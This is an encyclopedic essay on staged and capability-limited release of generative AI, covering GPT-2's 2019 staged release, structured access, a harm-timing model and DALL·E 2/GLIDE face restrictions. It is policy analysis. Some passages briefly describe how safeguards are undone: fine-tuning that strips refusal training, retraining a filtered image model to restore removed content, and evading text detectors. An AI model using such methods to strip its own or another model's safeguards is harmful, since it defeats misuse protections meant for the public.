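# Staged and capability-limited release of generative AI systems

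## What a limited first release is and the argument for it

In a limited first release, the developer of a generative AI system offers a weaker version before the full one, leaves out features, blocks certain subjects, or gives the full system to a few users before everyone else. The usual reason is to reduce harm. A system that drafts letters can also draft fraudulent ones, and developers expect less damage if people, institutions and network defenders have time to prepare. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made the practice famous in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. The company was still limiting its launches in June 2026, but the limits were of a different kind and the US government was involved in them.

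### Models, weights and release

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, rather than following handwritten rules, and produces new text, images, sound or video resembling them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers pass very large numbers of examples through a network of simple connected units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. Researchers call each strength a weight, or more loosely a parameter. For practical purposes, a finished model is a large file of weights.

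A developer can release a model by publishing its weights, which anyone can then download, run and modify. Such a model is called open-weight. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. People who download a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. A small number of harmful examples can undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests.

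The alternative is for the developer to keep the file of weights and let people send requests to the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which connects it to other companies' software. Users receive only the answers. Shevlane (2022) gave this arrangement its name in *Structured Access*. Shevlane starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Structured access lets people use the tool without getting a copy. The developer sets rules about who may use the system and for what, and restricts copying and modification so that users cannot build a version without the rules. OpenAI's GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was an early case. OpenAI approved users, sorted applications into safe, forbidden and case-by-case, and could cut off anyone who broke the terms.

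Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the file, however carefully chosen, would not limit people to good uses. Users would either know too little to run the system at all or know enough to use it however they like. Published information also spreads beyond its first recipients, and the developer cannot take it back if the harm turns out worse than expected.

The obvious drawback of structured access is that a company decides who may do what. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights lets each person use the technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it, so really sharing power requires a regulator or some other outside body. This is a fair point about publication, but it does little to reassure people in countries where no such body exists yet.

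Between the published file and the locked one lies a range of options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges them in six levels:

1. fully closed, with no access outside the developer
2. gradual or staged
3. hosted, where people use the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers
4. API access, which allows more research and sometimes fine-tuning
5. downloadable weights
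6. fully open, with training data and code as well

Toward the open end, outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, but the developer has less control over its risks. Staged release differs from the other five levels because it describes how access changes over time rather than a fixed amount of access. In practice, people can do less with a system than its level of access suggests. A downloadable model may be too large to run on any home computer, and *Beyond Release* (2025) treats resources, usability and usefulness as separate questions from whether a component is available.

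### Five ways to limit a first release

Developers have limited first releases in at least five ways:

- A smaller model: OpenAI published a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February 2019 and the full one, with 1.5 billion, that November, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, recount.
- Less realistic output: in 2022 OpenAI restricted photorealistic human faces in the preview of its image generator, DALL·E 2.
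- Missing features: Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code that a user needs to get text out of it.
- Fewer users: in June 2026 OpenAI gave its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners whom the US government had approved, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported.
- Blocked topics: the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that stopped mainly sexual pictures and let violence and gore through.

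Admitting fewer users does not change what the system can do. The other four are forms of capability-limited deployment, in which the developer removes, weakens or blocks some of the system's abilities. The restriction on faces limited fidelity, meaning how closely an output resembles the real thing.

These limits differ a good deal in precision. Shevlane calls model size a very imprecise control, because the smaller GPT-2 models were worse at everything, including harmless uses. The code missing from DialoGPT's release was hardly a limit, since a determined user could find a substitute online. A topic filter is narrower, but somebody has to decide what counts as unsafe, and Solaiman warns that blocking sensitive subjects can block whole groups of people. A filter also depends on restricted access, because people who download a model can switch the filter off. Restrictions on users can fail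 too, for example when people share passwords or a tester passes the weights to a friend.

Developers can combine a phased release with other safeguards. OpenAI said it paired the new capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol with "stronger safeguards and a phased release" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

### How "staged release" changed its meaning

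In 2019 "staged release" meant publishing the weights of successively larger models. Everybody got the same weak model on the same day, while only OpenAI and a few research partners had the strong one. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021 and traces how OpenAI soon moved from this approach with GPT-2 to an access platform for GPT-3. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has much less reason to start with a small model, because it can decide who gets access.

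Terms for the practice developed slowly. Solaiman's 2023 definition, release in stages over a predetermined time, covers both GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion, whose maker, Stability AI, offered a hosted version first and planned to publish the weights later. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists two separate measures in its catalogue of safety measures. "Staged release of model weights" means offering an API, observing what happens and then publishing the weights. "Gradual or incremental" release of access means starting with a small, selected group of users and expanding it into a large one.

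The second sense is now common among companies that never publish their weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) quotes Google describing how it tests internally, then with trusted outsiders, then with a small portion of its users. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists "staging the access to the model" among the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of open-weight models have stayed closer to the older idea. According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was released first to vetted security partners, then to a wider public through an API, and finally as downloadable weights.

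In the broad sense that covers all of these, a staged release happens in steps over time, each adding capability, features or users. But the change from smaller models to fewer users matters for the argument. Publishing a smaller model lets the public try a weak version before the strong capability is in circulation. If a developer instead admits 20 partners, the strong capability is already in use and the public learns about it from announcements. That may be fine for software flaws, where a few firms can repair programs that millions of people run, but it looks much less promising for forged articles or cloned voices, where the defence is partly a habit that each reader or listener has to acquire.

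### The argument in five premises

The full argument for a limited first release has five premises. Each is empirical, so one can state in advance what evidence would count against it.

1. **Harm rises with fidelity or capability.** A convincing forgery should do more damage than a clumsy one. Tse and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, as a case where better reasoning makes misuse more practicable if users can get round the safeguards. Records of misuse in which crude tools did as much harm as good ones would count against the premise. So would tests in which would-be fraudsters gained nothing from the stronger version, because their real difficulty was reaching victims or collecting the money.

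2. **The weaker version shows people what is coming.** It would be bad news for this premise if people who had used the weaker version predicted the full one no better than people who had not, or took false comfort from its mistakes. Solaiman mentions research on extremist text in which GPT-3 showed significantly higher risk than GPT-2, and draws the lesson that such work should start early, on weaker systems. The same finding can also serve as a warning, since anyone who had stopped at GPT-2 would have underestimated its successor.

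3. **People use the notice to adapt.** Adaptation here means changes in habits, institutions, software or law that lower the harm a given capability does. OpenAI hoped in 2019 that the public would learn to mistrust what it read a little more, and the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for such changes an "adaptation buffer". The evidence to look for is dates. If banks, newsrooms, software firms and legislatures changed nothing during the stage, or began only after the full release, the notice did no work. Even a change at the right time proves less than it seems to, because some of it would have happened anyway.

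4. **Nobody else supplies the full capability meanwhile.** Gipiškis and colleagues note that a single developer who releases an equally capable model without restrictions is enough to defeat everyone else's, because malicious users will go there. Theft and leaks have the same effect. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, which ended that staged release early. This is probably the easiest premise to check, since release dates are public, although someone still has to judge whether the rival system was really as good. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect control over how AI spreads to become less feasible as developers multiply, and for that reason urge governments and companies to work on adaptation directly.

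5. **The developer learns from each stage and will change course.** Solaiman and colleagues describe using findings from the smaller GPT-2 models to guide decisions about the larger ones, and OpenAI later made a general policy of this under the name iterative deployment. A timetable that the developer fixed beforehand and kept regardless of the findings would count against the premise, as would a run of many stages with no delay, redesign or withdrawal among them. There is also a problem with who does the finding. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the worry that outside testers may expect to lose their early access if they share unflattering results, and proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose them.

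The argument does not need all five to hold perfectly. A developer that learns a lot from a small group of users has a reason to start small even if the public learns nothing. But the claim that delay lowers harm *while people adapt* needs the first four together. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how much is lost when one fails.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the full version of a system does 100 units of harm a month until people adapt, which takes nine months, and 40 units a month afterwards. A weaker version does 20 units a month throughout. The developer can release the full version at once, or offer the weaker version for nine months and then the full one. The table shows the harm from each option over 18 months.

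| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–9 | Months 10–18 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate full release | 300 | 600 | 360 | 1,260 |
| Nine-month stage, people adapt to the weaker version | 60 | 120 | 360 | 540 |
| Nine-month stage, people learn nothing from it | 60 | 120 | 900 | 1,080 |
| Nine-month stage, people adapt, but a rival offers the full capability after three months | 60 | 600 | 360 | 1,020 |

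In the good case, the stage prevents 720 units of harm, more than half the total. If people learn nothing from the weaker version, it prevents only 180. The nine bad months still happen, but later, and the whole reduction comes from starting with nine months at 20 units each instead of ending with nine more at 40, as an immediate release would have. So three quarters of the benefit in the good case (540 of 720 units) depends on adaptation, and the rest comes from postponement alone.

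The rival reduces the plan's benefit almost as much as the failure to learn does. People still adapt and are ready by month ten, but they face the full capability from the fourth month, so the plan prevents only 240 units. If the rival arrives after three months and people learn nothing until then, the total is 1,200 and the plan prevents only 60 units.

These totals leave out the good that the full version would have done during the stage, which must be subtracted from the saving. Suppose the full version provides a fixed amount of extra benefit each month over the weaker one, measured in the same units as the harm. A nine-month stage gives up nine months of that benefit. If people adapt, the stage is worthwhile as long as the extra benefit is below 80 units a month (720 divided by nine). If they learn nothing, the limit drops to 20.

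If the rival's system is just as useful and no more harmful, the public goes without the extra benefit for only three months, and the limit is again 80 units a month (240 divided by three). Competition therefore makes the stage matter less, but doesn't make it a mistake for society. The developer may well see it as a mistake, because it loses customers to the rival for six months.

### When attackers and defenders wait for different lengths of time

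The example treats "people" as a single group, which hides the serious objection that a restriction may delay defenders longer than attackers. Commey (2026) models this possibility in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. In the model, a well-resourced attacker who cannot get the restricted system tries to get a substitute by stealing the weights, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a foreign release. Ordinary defenders also look for a substitute, but they usually have less money and are less willing to act unscrupulously. Each group finds a substitute at a random time, at an average yearly rate of $\lambda_S$ for attackers and $\lambda_D$ for defenders, so the average waits are $1/\lambda_S$ and $1/\lambda_D$ years.

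Commey proves that, if later time counts for less, restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if $\lambda_S$ is larger than $\lambda_D$. In the paper's illustrative baseline, attackers wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. This does not show that the developer should publish everything, because an open release gives nearly the whole capability to opportunistic criminals who would never have found a substitute on their own, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

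The model also covers the newer kind of staged release, where selected defenders get the system first and the public gets it after a window of $\tau$ years. For the window to give a real head start, the defenders must finish installing their protection before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate $\mu$, the probability of that is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

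Whether a window is long enough depends on how fast both defenders and attackers move. If defenders need two years on average ($\mu = 0.5$) and attackers need three months ($\lambda_S = 4$), a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely raise that figure. With Commey's baseline rates, where defenders need about five months on average ($\mu = 2.5$), a nine-month window succeeds about two-thirds of the time.

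Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions: permanent controlled access, a window for defenders followed by public release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with almost no safeguards. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defenders' window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges the analyst allows. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations under narrow ranges and 32.3% under wide ones. The size of the benefits lost by restricting release mattered at least as much as the attackers' speed. Controlled access came out best in 31.5% of the combinations where open release brought the least extra benefit, and in 6.5% of those where it brought the most.

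## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model released in four sizes

Staged release got its name from GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, so it can continue any opening a user gives it. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). For the best-known sample, a person wrote two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them in the style of a news report that included a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. A good sample usually took a few tries. On subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable, but the model also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

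### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI had trained four versions of GPT-2 with different numbers of parameters. It published them one at a time, as Solaiman and colleagues describe in the company's final report on the release.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and some of the code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
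| August | 774 million | 50% | A first version of the report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector |

OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. These are the same models.

In February, OpenAI had no public plan for the sequence of releases shown in the table. It announced that it would not release the trained model, offered the smallest version for experiments, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in an update in May.

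OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post fake or abusive content on social media, and produce spam or phishing messages. It expected that the public would need to be more sceptical of online text, as it already had to be of images because of faked videos. It also conceded from the start that other researchers could reproduce the model. Withholding it would limit how many groups could do so at first and give AI researchers time to discuss what to publish. By November the company was placing more emphasis on adaptation. Solaiman and colleagues hoped the nine months had given researchers a chance to reduce the risks and the public time to grow more mistrustful.

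OpenAI also based the stages on what others could already do. When it released the 355-million-parameter version in May, it judged the risk of misuse to be higher than for the smallest model but substantially lower than for the largest, and it noted that many groups could already train something similar. That is a sensible reason to stop withholding a model, but it also means that the May release added little to what capable groups could already do.

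### How OpenAI came to hold the model back

Shevlane interviewed people at OpenAI for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, and their accounts are messier than the reasons given publicly. Staff experimented with GPT-2 during 2018 and asked outsiders whether "deep fakes for text" were a concern. Some of those outsiders urged them not to release it before that year's American midterm elections. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled using it around the turn of the year to generate fake news about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted the samples for colleagues and noted how few attempts each had taken, and the colleagues became much more worried.

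Cameron gave two further motives. First, OpenAI wanted to make the symbolic point that a laboratory could break the habit of publishing everything, so that doing so would be easier in five years, when it might matter much more. Its 2018 charter had already predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. Second, Cameron's group wanted to set the terms of the debate before Google released similar systems. In a January 2019 blog post, Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system, and the group expected Google to release such things without much discussion.

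So the release was partly a rehearsal, which can succeed even if GPT-2 itself was never very dangerous. This complicates the argument that a staged release gives people time to adapt, because people asked to prepare for a danger may reasonably want to know how much of the warning is practice.

### Did the larger versions convince more readers?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran the main tests. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, then asked people recruited online how credible the resulting story was. In the first set of surveys they chose the texts by hand because, according to the *Appendix* (2020) to their published study, a propagandist with good English and some spare time would also pick the best outputs. They threw out texts that had bad grammar, contained factual errors or drifted off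 topic, such as one that moved from Kim Jong Un to a recipe for green Easter cake.

Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found selected texts from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the rating of real *Times* articles. One text from the 774-million version scored higher than the real article.

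These figures seem to clash with the ones in OpenAI's August post, where 72% of "one cohort" found GPT-2's text credible and 83% found the *Times* credible. The most likely explanation is that the August figures describe a single text. The 72% comes from an article that Kreps and McCain wrote for *Foreign Affairs*. The sample passage in Majalla's reprint of that article, *Not Your Father's Bots*, is one of three texts from the 355-million-parameter version in the *Appendix*. If that text scored 72% and the three together averaged 66%, the other two averaged about 63%.

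The gap between 75% for a single GPT-2 text and 83% for a real article could be due to chance. About 125 people read each text in the first survey round and about 100 in later rounds, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly seven to nine points. The difference could also be real, so "statistically similar" should not be taken to mean "equal".

Hand selection hides how often a model fails, so Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up without it. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three versions. A script removed advertisements and other stray text, but nobody discarded the bad stories. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on scales from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the sum to run from 1 to 10. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter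 version and 6.91 for the full model.

The first difference was statistically significant and the second was not. The full model received slightly more perfect marks, from 19 of its 200 readers, against 14 for the 774-million version. Many readers complained that they could not follow the logic, and some suspected fake news. None said they thought a machine had written the story. One reader of the 355-million version noticed that its story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars.

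OpenAI cited the small last increase in credibility, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model in November. By the same logic, the larger increase before it, from 6.07 to 6.72, was a reason to be careful with the 774-million version, but OpenAI had already released that version in August, before the follow-up was finished. The August post described the earlier credibility results as making the company more cautious about releasing language models. None of these surveys included the 124-million version, so they don't measure the difference in credibility between the public and private models in February, when the gap between them was widest.

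A generated story also needs more than credibility to do harm. Kreps, McCain and Brundage found in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) that reading the generated stories did little to change people's views on foreign policy. (Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and the company gave the other two early access under a non-disclosure agreement.) That result is reassuring about propaganda meant to change people's views, but Kreps and McCain point out in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* that the Russian operation of 2016 was trying to entrench existing ones. They also found that readers could spot mistakes in a generated story and still believe it.

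If readers forgive mistakes, a bigger model gives a propagandist less of an advantage. Kreps and McCain come close to this conclusion in their *Foreign Affairs* article. They argue that the exact output hardly matters, because a human writes the false opening and the model only has to follow it with something plausible. For some other purposes, even the smallest version, available to anyone from February, was good enough. Solaiman and colleagues mention a study in which Adelani and others fine-tuned this 124-million-parameter version on customer reviews and got convincing fake reviews for Yelp and Amazon.

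### Did larger versions make detection harder?

OpenAI also measured how well software could tell GPT-2's writing from human writing. In its main tests, half the texts were written by people and half were generated, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simplest detector used only the frequency of words and word pairs.

The way text was generated mattered as much as the model's size. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one. Drawing from the whole range produces occasional odd words, as in human writing, while drawing only from the 40 most likely words, a setting known as top-K 40, makes the text more predictable.

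| Detector | How the text was drawn | Accuracy on 124 million | Accuracy on 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | Whole range of words | 88% | 74% |
| Word frequencies | 40 likeliest words | 97% | 93% |
| RoBERTa | Various methods | – | About 95% |

RoBERTa is a separate language model that processes text but does not generate it. OpenAI trained it further on examples of real and generated writing, and it detected generated text much better than a method based on counting words. The 95% accuracy applies to fairly long passages. Accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 English words, longer than many social media posts.

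People and detection software tend to miss different machine-generated texts. Solaiman and colleagues cite work by Ippolito and others in which human judges had the most trouble with text generated by picking each word from a short list of likely ones, which software catches most easily. In the same work, online workers did no better than chance, while university students who had first gone through some examples together did much better. This modestly supports the idea that readers can learn to recognise AI output, though later experiments are a better guide to how much they can learn.

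Tests of detectors trained on one version and used on another provide the most direct evidence about staging. In tests with nucleus sampling, which picks each word from a variable-length list of likely ones, a RoBERTa detector trained on text from the 124-million-parameter version was right about 79% of the time on the full model's text. A detector trained on the full model's own text reached 96%, and it did very slightly better on the smaller versions. A defender who practised only on the public model would therefore have been poorly prepared for the next one, which counts against the premise that a weak version shows people what is coming. OpenAI partly made up for this in May by publishing around 250,000 sample texts for each version and setting, including the versions it was still withholding.

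Even a detector with 95% accuracy is far from useful on its own. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a website receives a million articles, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 machine-written articles but wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged articles were written by people. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

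Attackers can make generated text harder to detect by training the generator further on their own material. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews and left its detector unchanged, the detector's accuracy fell to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected platforms to rely more on other clues, such as how fast an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address.

### Four partners and a watch on the forums

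OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions. Cornell studied readers, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, including manifestos by mass shooters and speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The resulting models stayed mostly consistent with each ideology and picked up its vocabulary. An existing detector missed most of their output, but it almost never mislabeled human writing as machine-generated. The Middlebury researchers saw some use in that, because when flags are nearly always right, even 1% or 2% of an account's posts being flagged gives investigators grounds for suspicion.

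The partnership terms were strict. Partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and had to report every four weeks. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds. The terms limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Nothing suggests that OpenAI blocked an unwelcome result, and Middlebury's was unflattering. Still, OpenAI had only four partners and could veto publication by any of them.

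Meanwhile, OpenAI looked for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into amateurs, people with moderate programming skills, and well-funded professionals such as state agencies. Staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse and believed that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted most of the discussion, which had died down by mid-May. These people seemed to know little about machine learning. A few had explicit plans, but OpenAI saw no sign of anyone writing the code to carry them out.

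This method works best on careless amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues admitted they could not rule out work by sophisticated criminals or states, and knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI did not have the resources to pursue these actors and left that work to governments and specialist firms.

### Other groups build their own

By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI was encouraged that none had yet published a full-size model, but within days at least one had.

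Shevlane follows several of these projects in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced a replica and said he would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, with no previous experience of the software or the type of model, and had used about $43,000 worth of computing time that Google gave him. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called him and explained how such a model might serve disinformation campaigns. Leahy was moved but still inclined to publish.

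After the argument about GPT-2's own dangers failed to persuade Leahy, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, tried one about future systems. He told Leahy that GPT-2 itself would probably do little damage, but that researchers ought to get used to letting each other take their time. Leahy agreed at once and did not release his model, which later turned out to be noticeably worse than the original.

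On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a model with 1.5 billion parameters that performed slightly below the full GPT-2 and above the 774-million-parameter version. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and better controls over the text it generated. Neither team spoke to OpenAI's policy staff before releasing its model.

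Google had helped with most of these projects. Its cloud computing division wanted researchers to train large models on Google's chips, because anyone building on that work would then find it easiest to use the same chips. It gave the Brown students free computing time and asked them to release their model quietly. The chip company Nvidia had a similar interest, and published code for training far larger models but not the model it had trained.

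Established companies were more cooperative. Hugging Face and AI21 held back their larger models to match OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought people exaggerated the danger of fake news. Google, Microsoft and Facebook also withheld some models. Shevlane argues that this was partly because companies have review procedures, lawyers and press officers, which universities mostly lack. An appeal for restraint could reach a few dozen firms but not every capable student.

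Shevlane estimates that the staged release kept a comparable model out of a malicious user's reach for about four to seven months. This is the margin, the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability from any source. OpenAI's schedule ran for nine months, so towards the end OpenAI was withholding something that people could already download elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledged this in November and explained that it had kept to its original plan in order to complete a test case. Cameron told Shevlane that the other models had nevertheless influenced the decision to release. It is hard to find a point at which OpenAI's research on risk changed the timetable, and no stage led to a redesign or a withdrawal.

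### The quarrel over publishing

Some researchers dismissed the February announcement as a publicity stunt, and OpenAI had added to the suspicion by letting journalists try the model before most scientists could. Others objected that GPT-2 was an ordinary advance. On one standard test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles, it scored 17.48, compared with the previous record of 18.3 (lower is better). One researcher mocked the idea that this improvement made the model dangerous. But a small gain in average prediction can come with a noticeable gain in the quality of whole paragraphs, which was what worried OpenAI.

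The argument from open science was more substantial. Several researchers told Shevlane that nobody can learn what a model does, including what harm it might do, until many people have tried it. One of them, a doctoral student at Berkeley, acknowledged that by the time open publication has shown that people can misuse a model, it is too late to withhold it.

The most developed criticism came from the team behind Grover, a model similar to GPT-2. The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built Grover in about two months and announced it in late May. Grover wrote fake news from a headline and the name of a publication, and readers trusted its propaganda more than propaganda written by humans. The team then converted Grover into a detector, and the largest version recognised Grover texts with 92% accuracy. The team argued from this result that the best defence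 against a generator is the generator itself, so developers should release it. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was withholding such models, because defenders would have no defence when an adversary built one.

Solaiman and colleagues replied that publishing a generator also helps people who want to misuse it, and that any detector can be evaded. They also found in experiments that RoBERTa, which cannot easily write articles, detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of the same capacity did. If this holds generally, a defender needs many samples of the generator's output, but not the generator itself.

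I think OpenAI had the stronger argument on the narrow question, though Zellers had a real grievance. His group had asked to study GPT-2 before building Grover, and OpenAI offered a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights or any way to change how it chose words. The samples OpenAI published in May were similarly limited, covering two sampling methods but not nucleus sampling, whose output later proved the hardest to detect. Attackers could use that method, but defenders relying on OpenAI's samples had no examples of the text it produced.

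The refusal also worked against OpenAI. Both the Grover team and the Brown students had first wanted to study GPT-2, and they built their own models when they could not get proper access. Shevlane concludes that the narrow partnership scheme helped cause the replications that undercut the release. Grover's makers withheld their largest generator from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email, vetting them largely by looking up their names on Google. In September, with similar models already public, they released it to everyone.

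In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported divided opinion outside OpenAI. Cohen, of the Brown project, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging had achieved little because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned the fanfare. Clark answered that researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. His answer defends staged release as practice for such work, rather than defending the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous.

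### What the lack of misuse can show, and the price of a GPT-2 today

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which is some evidence about amateurs. If unskilled spammers had been waiting for a text generator, the forums would probably have shown more than idle talk. Solaiman and colleagues reasonably concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than they had feared.

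The record is much weaker evidence about anyone else. A competent propagandist would not discuss the work on a public forum, and both readers and software had trouble recognising GPT-2's output. The record also cannot show whether the staged release worked, because little misuse would be expected both if the delay had prevented harm and if there had been no harm to prevent. Nobody knows what would have happened after a full release in February. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had treated GPT-2 with outsized caution, but Brundage rejected that account.

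It is also hard to justify the next stage of a release by a lack of misuse in the first. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output became more reliable. If so, the lack of misuse may only mean that the first model was too weak to be worth misusing. The months after the full release provide better evidence, but by then nobody could withdraw the model.

The cost of training protected GPT-2 from replication only briefly. Shevlane estimates that the computing for a replica in 2019 cost $25,000 to $50,000, while researchers at Salesforce estimated $250,000 for the original. The Brown students used $500,000 worth of free computing time on ten attempts, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained a full-size model in 24 hours on a single rented machine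 for $672, and by early 2026 he had brought the cost of matching GPT-2 below $100.

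## DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022: restricting realistic faces

When OpenAI moved from text to images, it kept certain subjects out of the training data, which was a more precise restriction than limiting model size. The first model of this kind that it published was GLIDE, which generates an image from a written description. GLIDE is a diffusion model, which means it is trained to remove random noise that has been added to images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the description.

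Human judges preferred GLIDE's pictures to those of DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator, for photorealism in 87% of comparisons (Nichol, Dhariwal et al., 2021). Nichol and colleagues expected the full model to let unskilled people make convincing disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of real people). In December 2021 OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 3.5 billion parameters, and released a 300-million-parameter model trained only on filtered pictures.

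### What OpenAI removed from GLIDE

The team collected several hundred million captioned pictures and removed those showing people, violent objects or two hate symbols, the swastika and the Confederate flag. About 67 million pictures remained, according to OpenAI's *Model card* for the release. The team set the people filter to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people in them, and found no missed pictures in a check of 1,024 samples.

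The team then tried to get forbidden pictures out of the small model, and none of their prompts produced a recognisable human. But the model could still do inpainting, or fill in an erased part of an existing picture to match a description. A forger could, for instance, keep a real person's face and change the scene around it. Nichol and colleagues left the misuse of inpainting to further research.

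OpenAI's researchers also combined the filtered GLIDE with CLIP, a public OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption and that hobbyists already used to steer image generators. With this steering, GLIDE produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. Another public image model did about as well when steered the same way, so the release added little to what people could already make. The filtered model was also worse at subjects nobody had meant to remove, such as an orange triangle or the recycling symbol, probably because it had learned from fewer pictures.

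The released model was both smaller and filtered, so the team also trained a small, unfiltered model, which helps separate the effects of size and filtering. Based on the team's ratings, judges would pick the full model's picture as more realistic than the small unfiltered model's about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Making the model more than ten times smaller therefore removed only some of the realism, while the filter kept faces out.

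Anyone with the weights could undo the filtering. Volunteers at LAION, which assembles open datasets of captioned images, trained the filtered model on roughly 30 million more samples and named the result *laionide*. They demonstrated a later version by comparing it with OpenAI's original on a prompt about people walking with umbrellas in the rain. Stability AI, which soon released Stable Diffusion, donated the computing power.

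### One limit on DALL·E 2's ability and several on its use

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022 but did not publish its weights. People used the model through a website, so OpenAI could put checks between them and the model. It had more reason to do so this time because it had left ordinary pictures of people in the training data. One early tester called the model "actually excellent at faces", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022).

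| Limit | What OpenAI did | Effect on the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removed graphic violence and sexual pictures before training | Lowered its ability |
| Content filters | Refused prompts and uploads that broke its rules on violent, adult or political content | None |
| Public figures | Refused to depict political figures, and from June any public figure | None |
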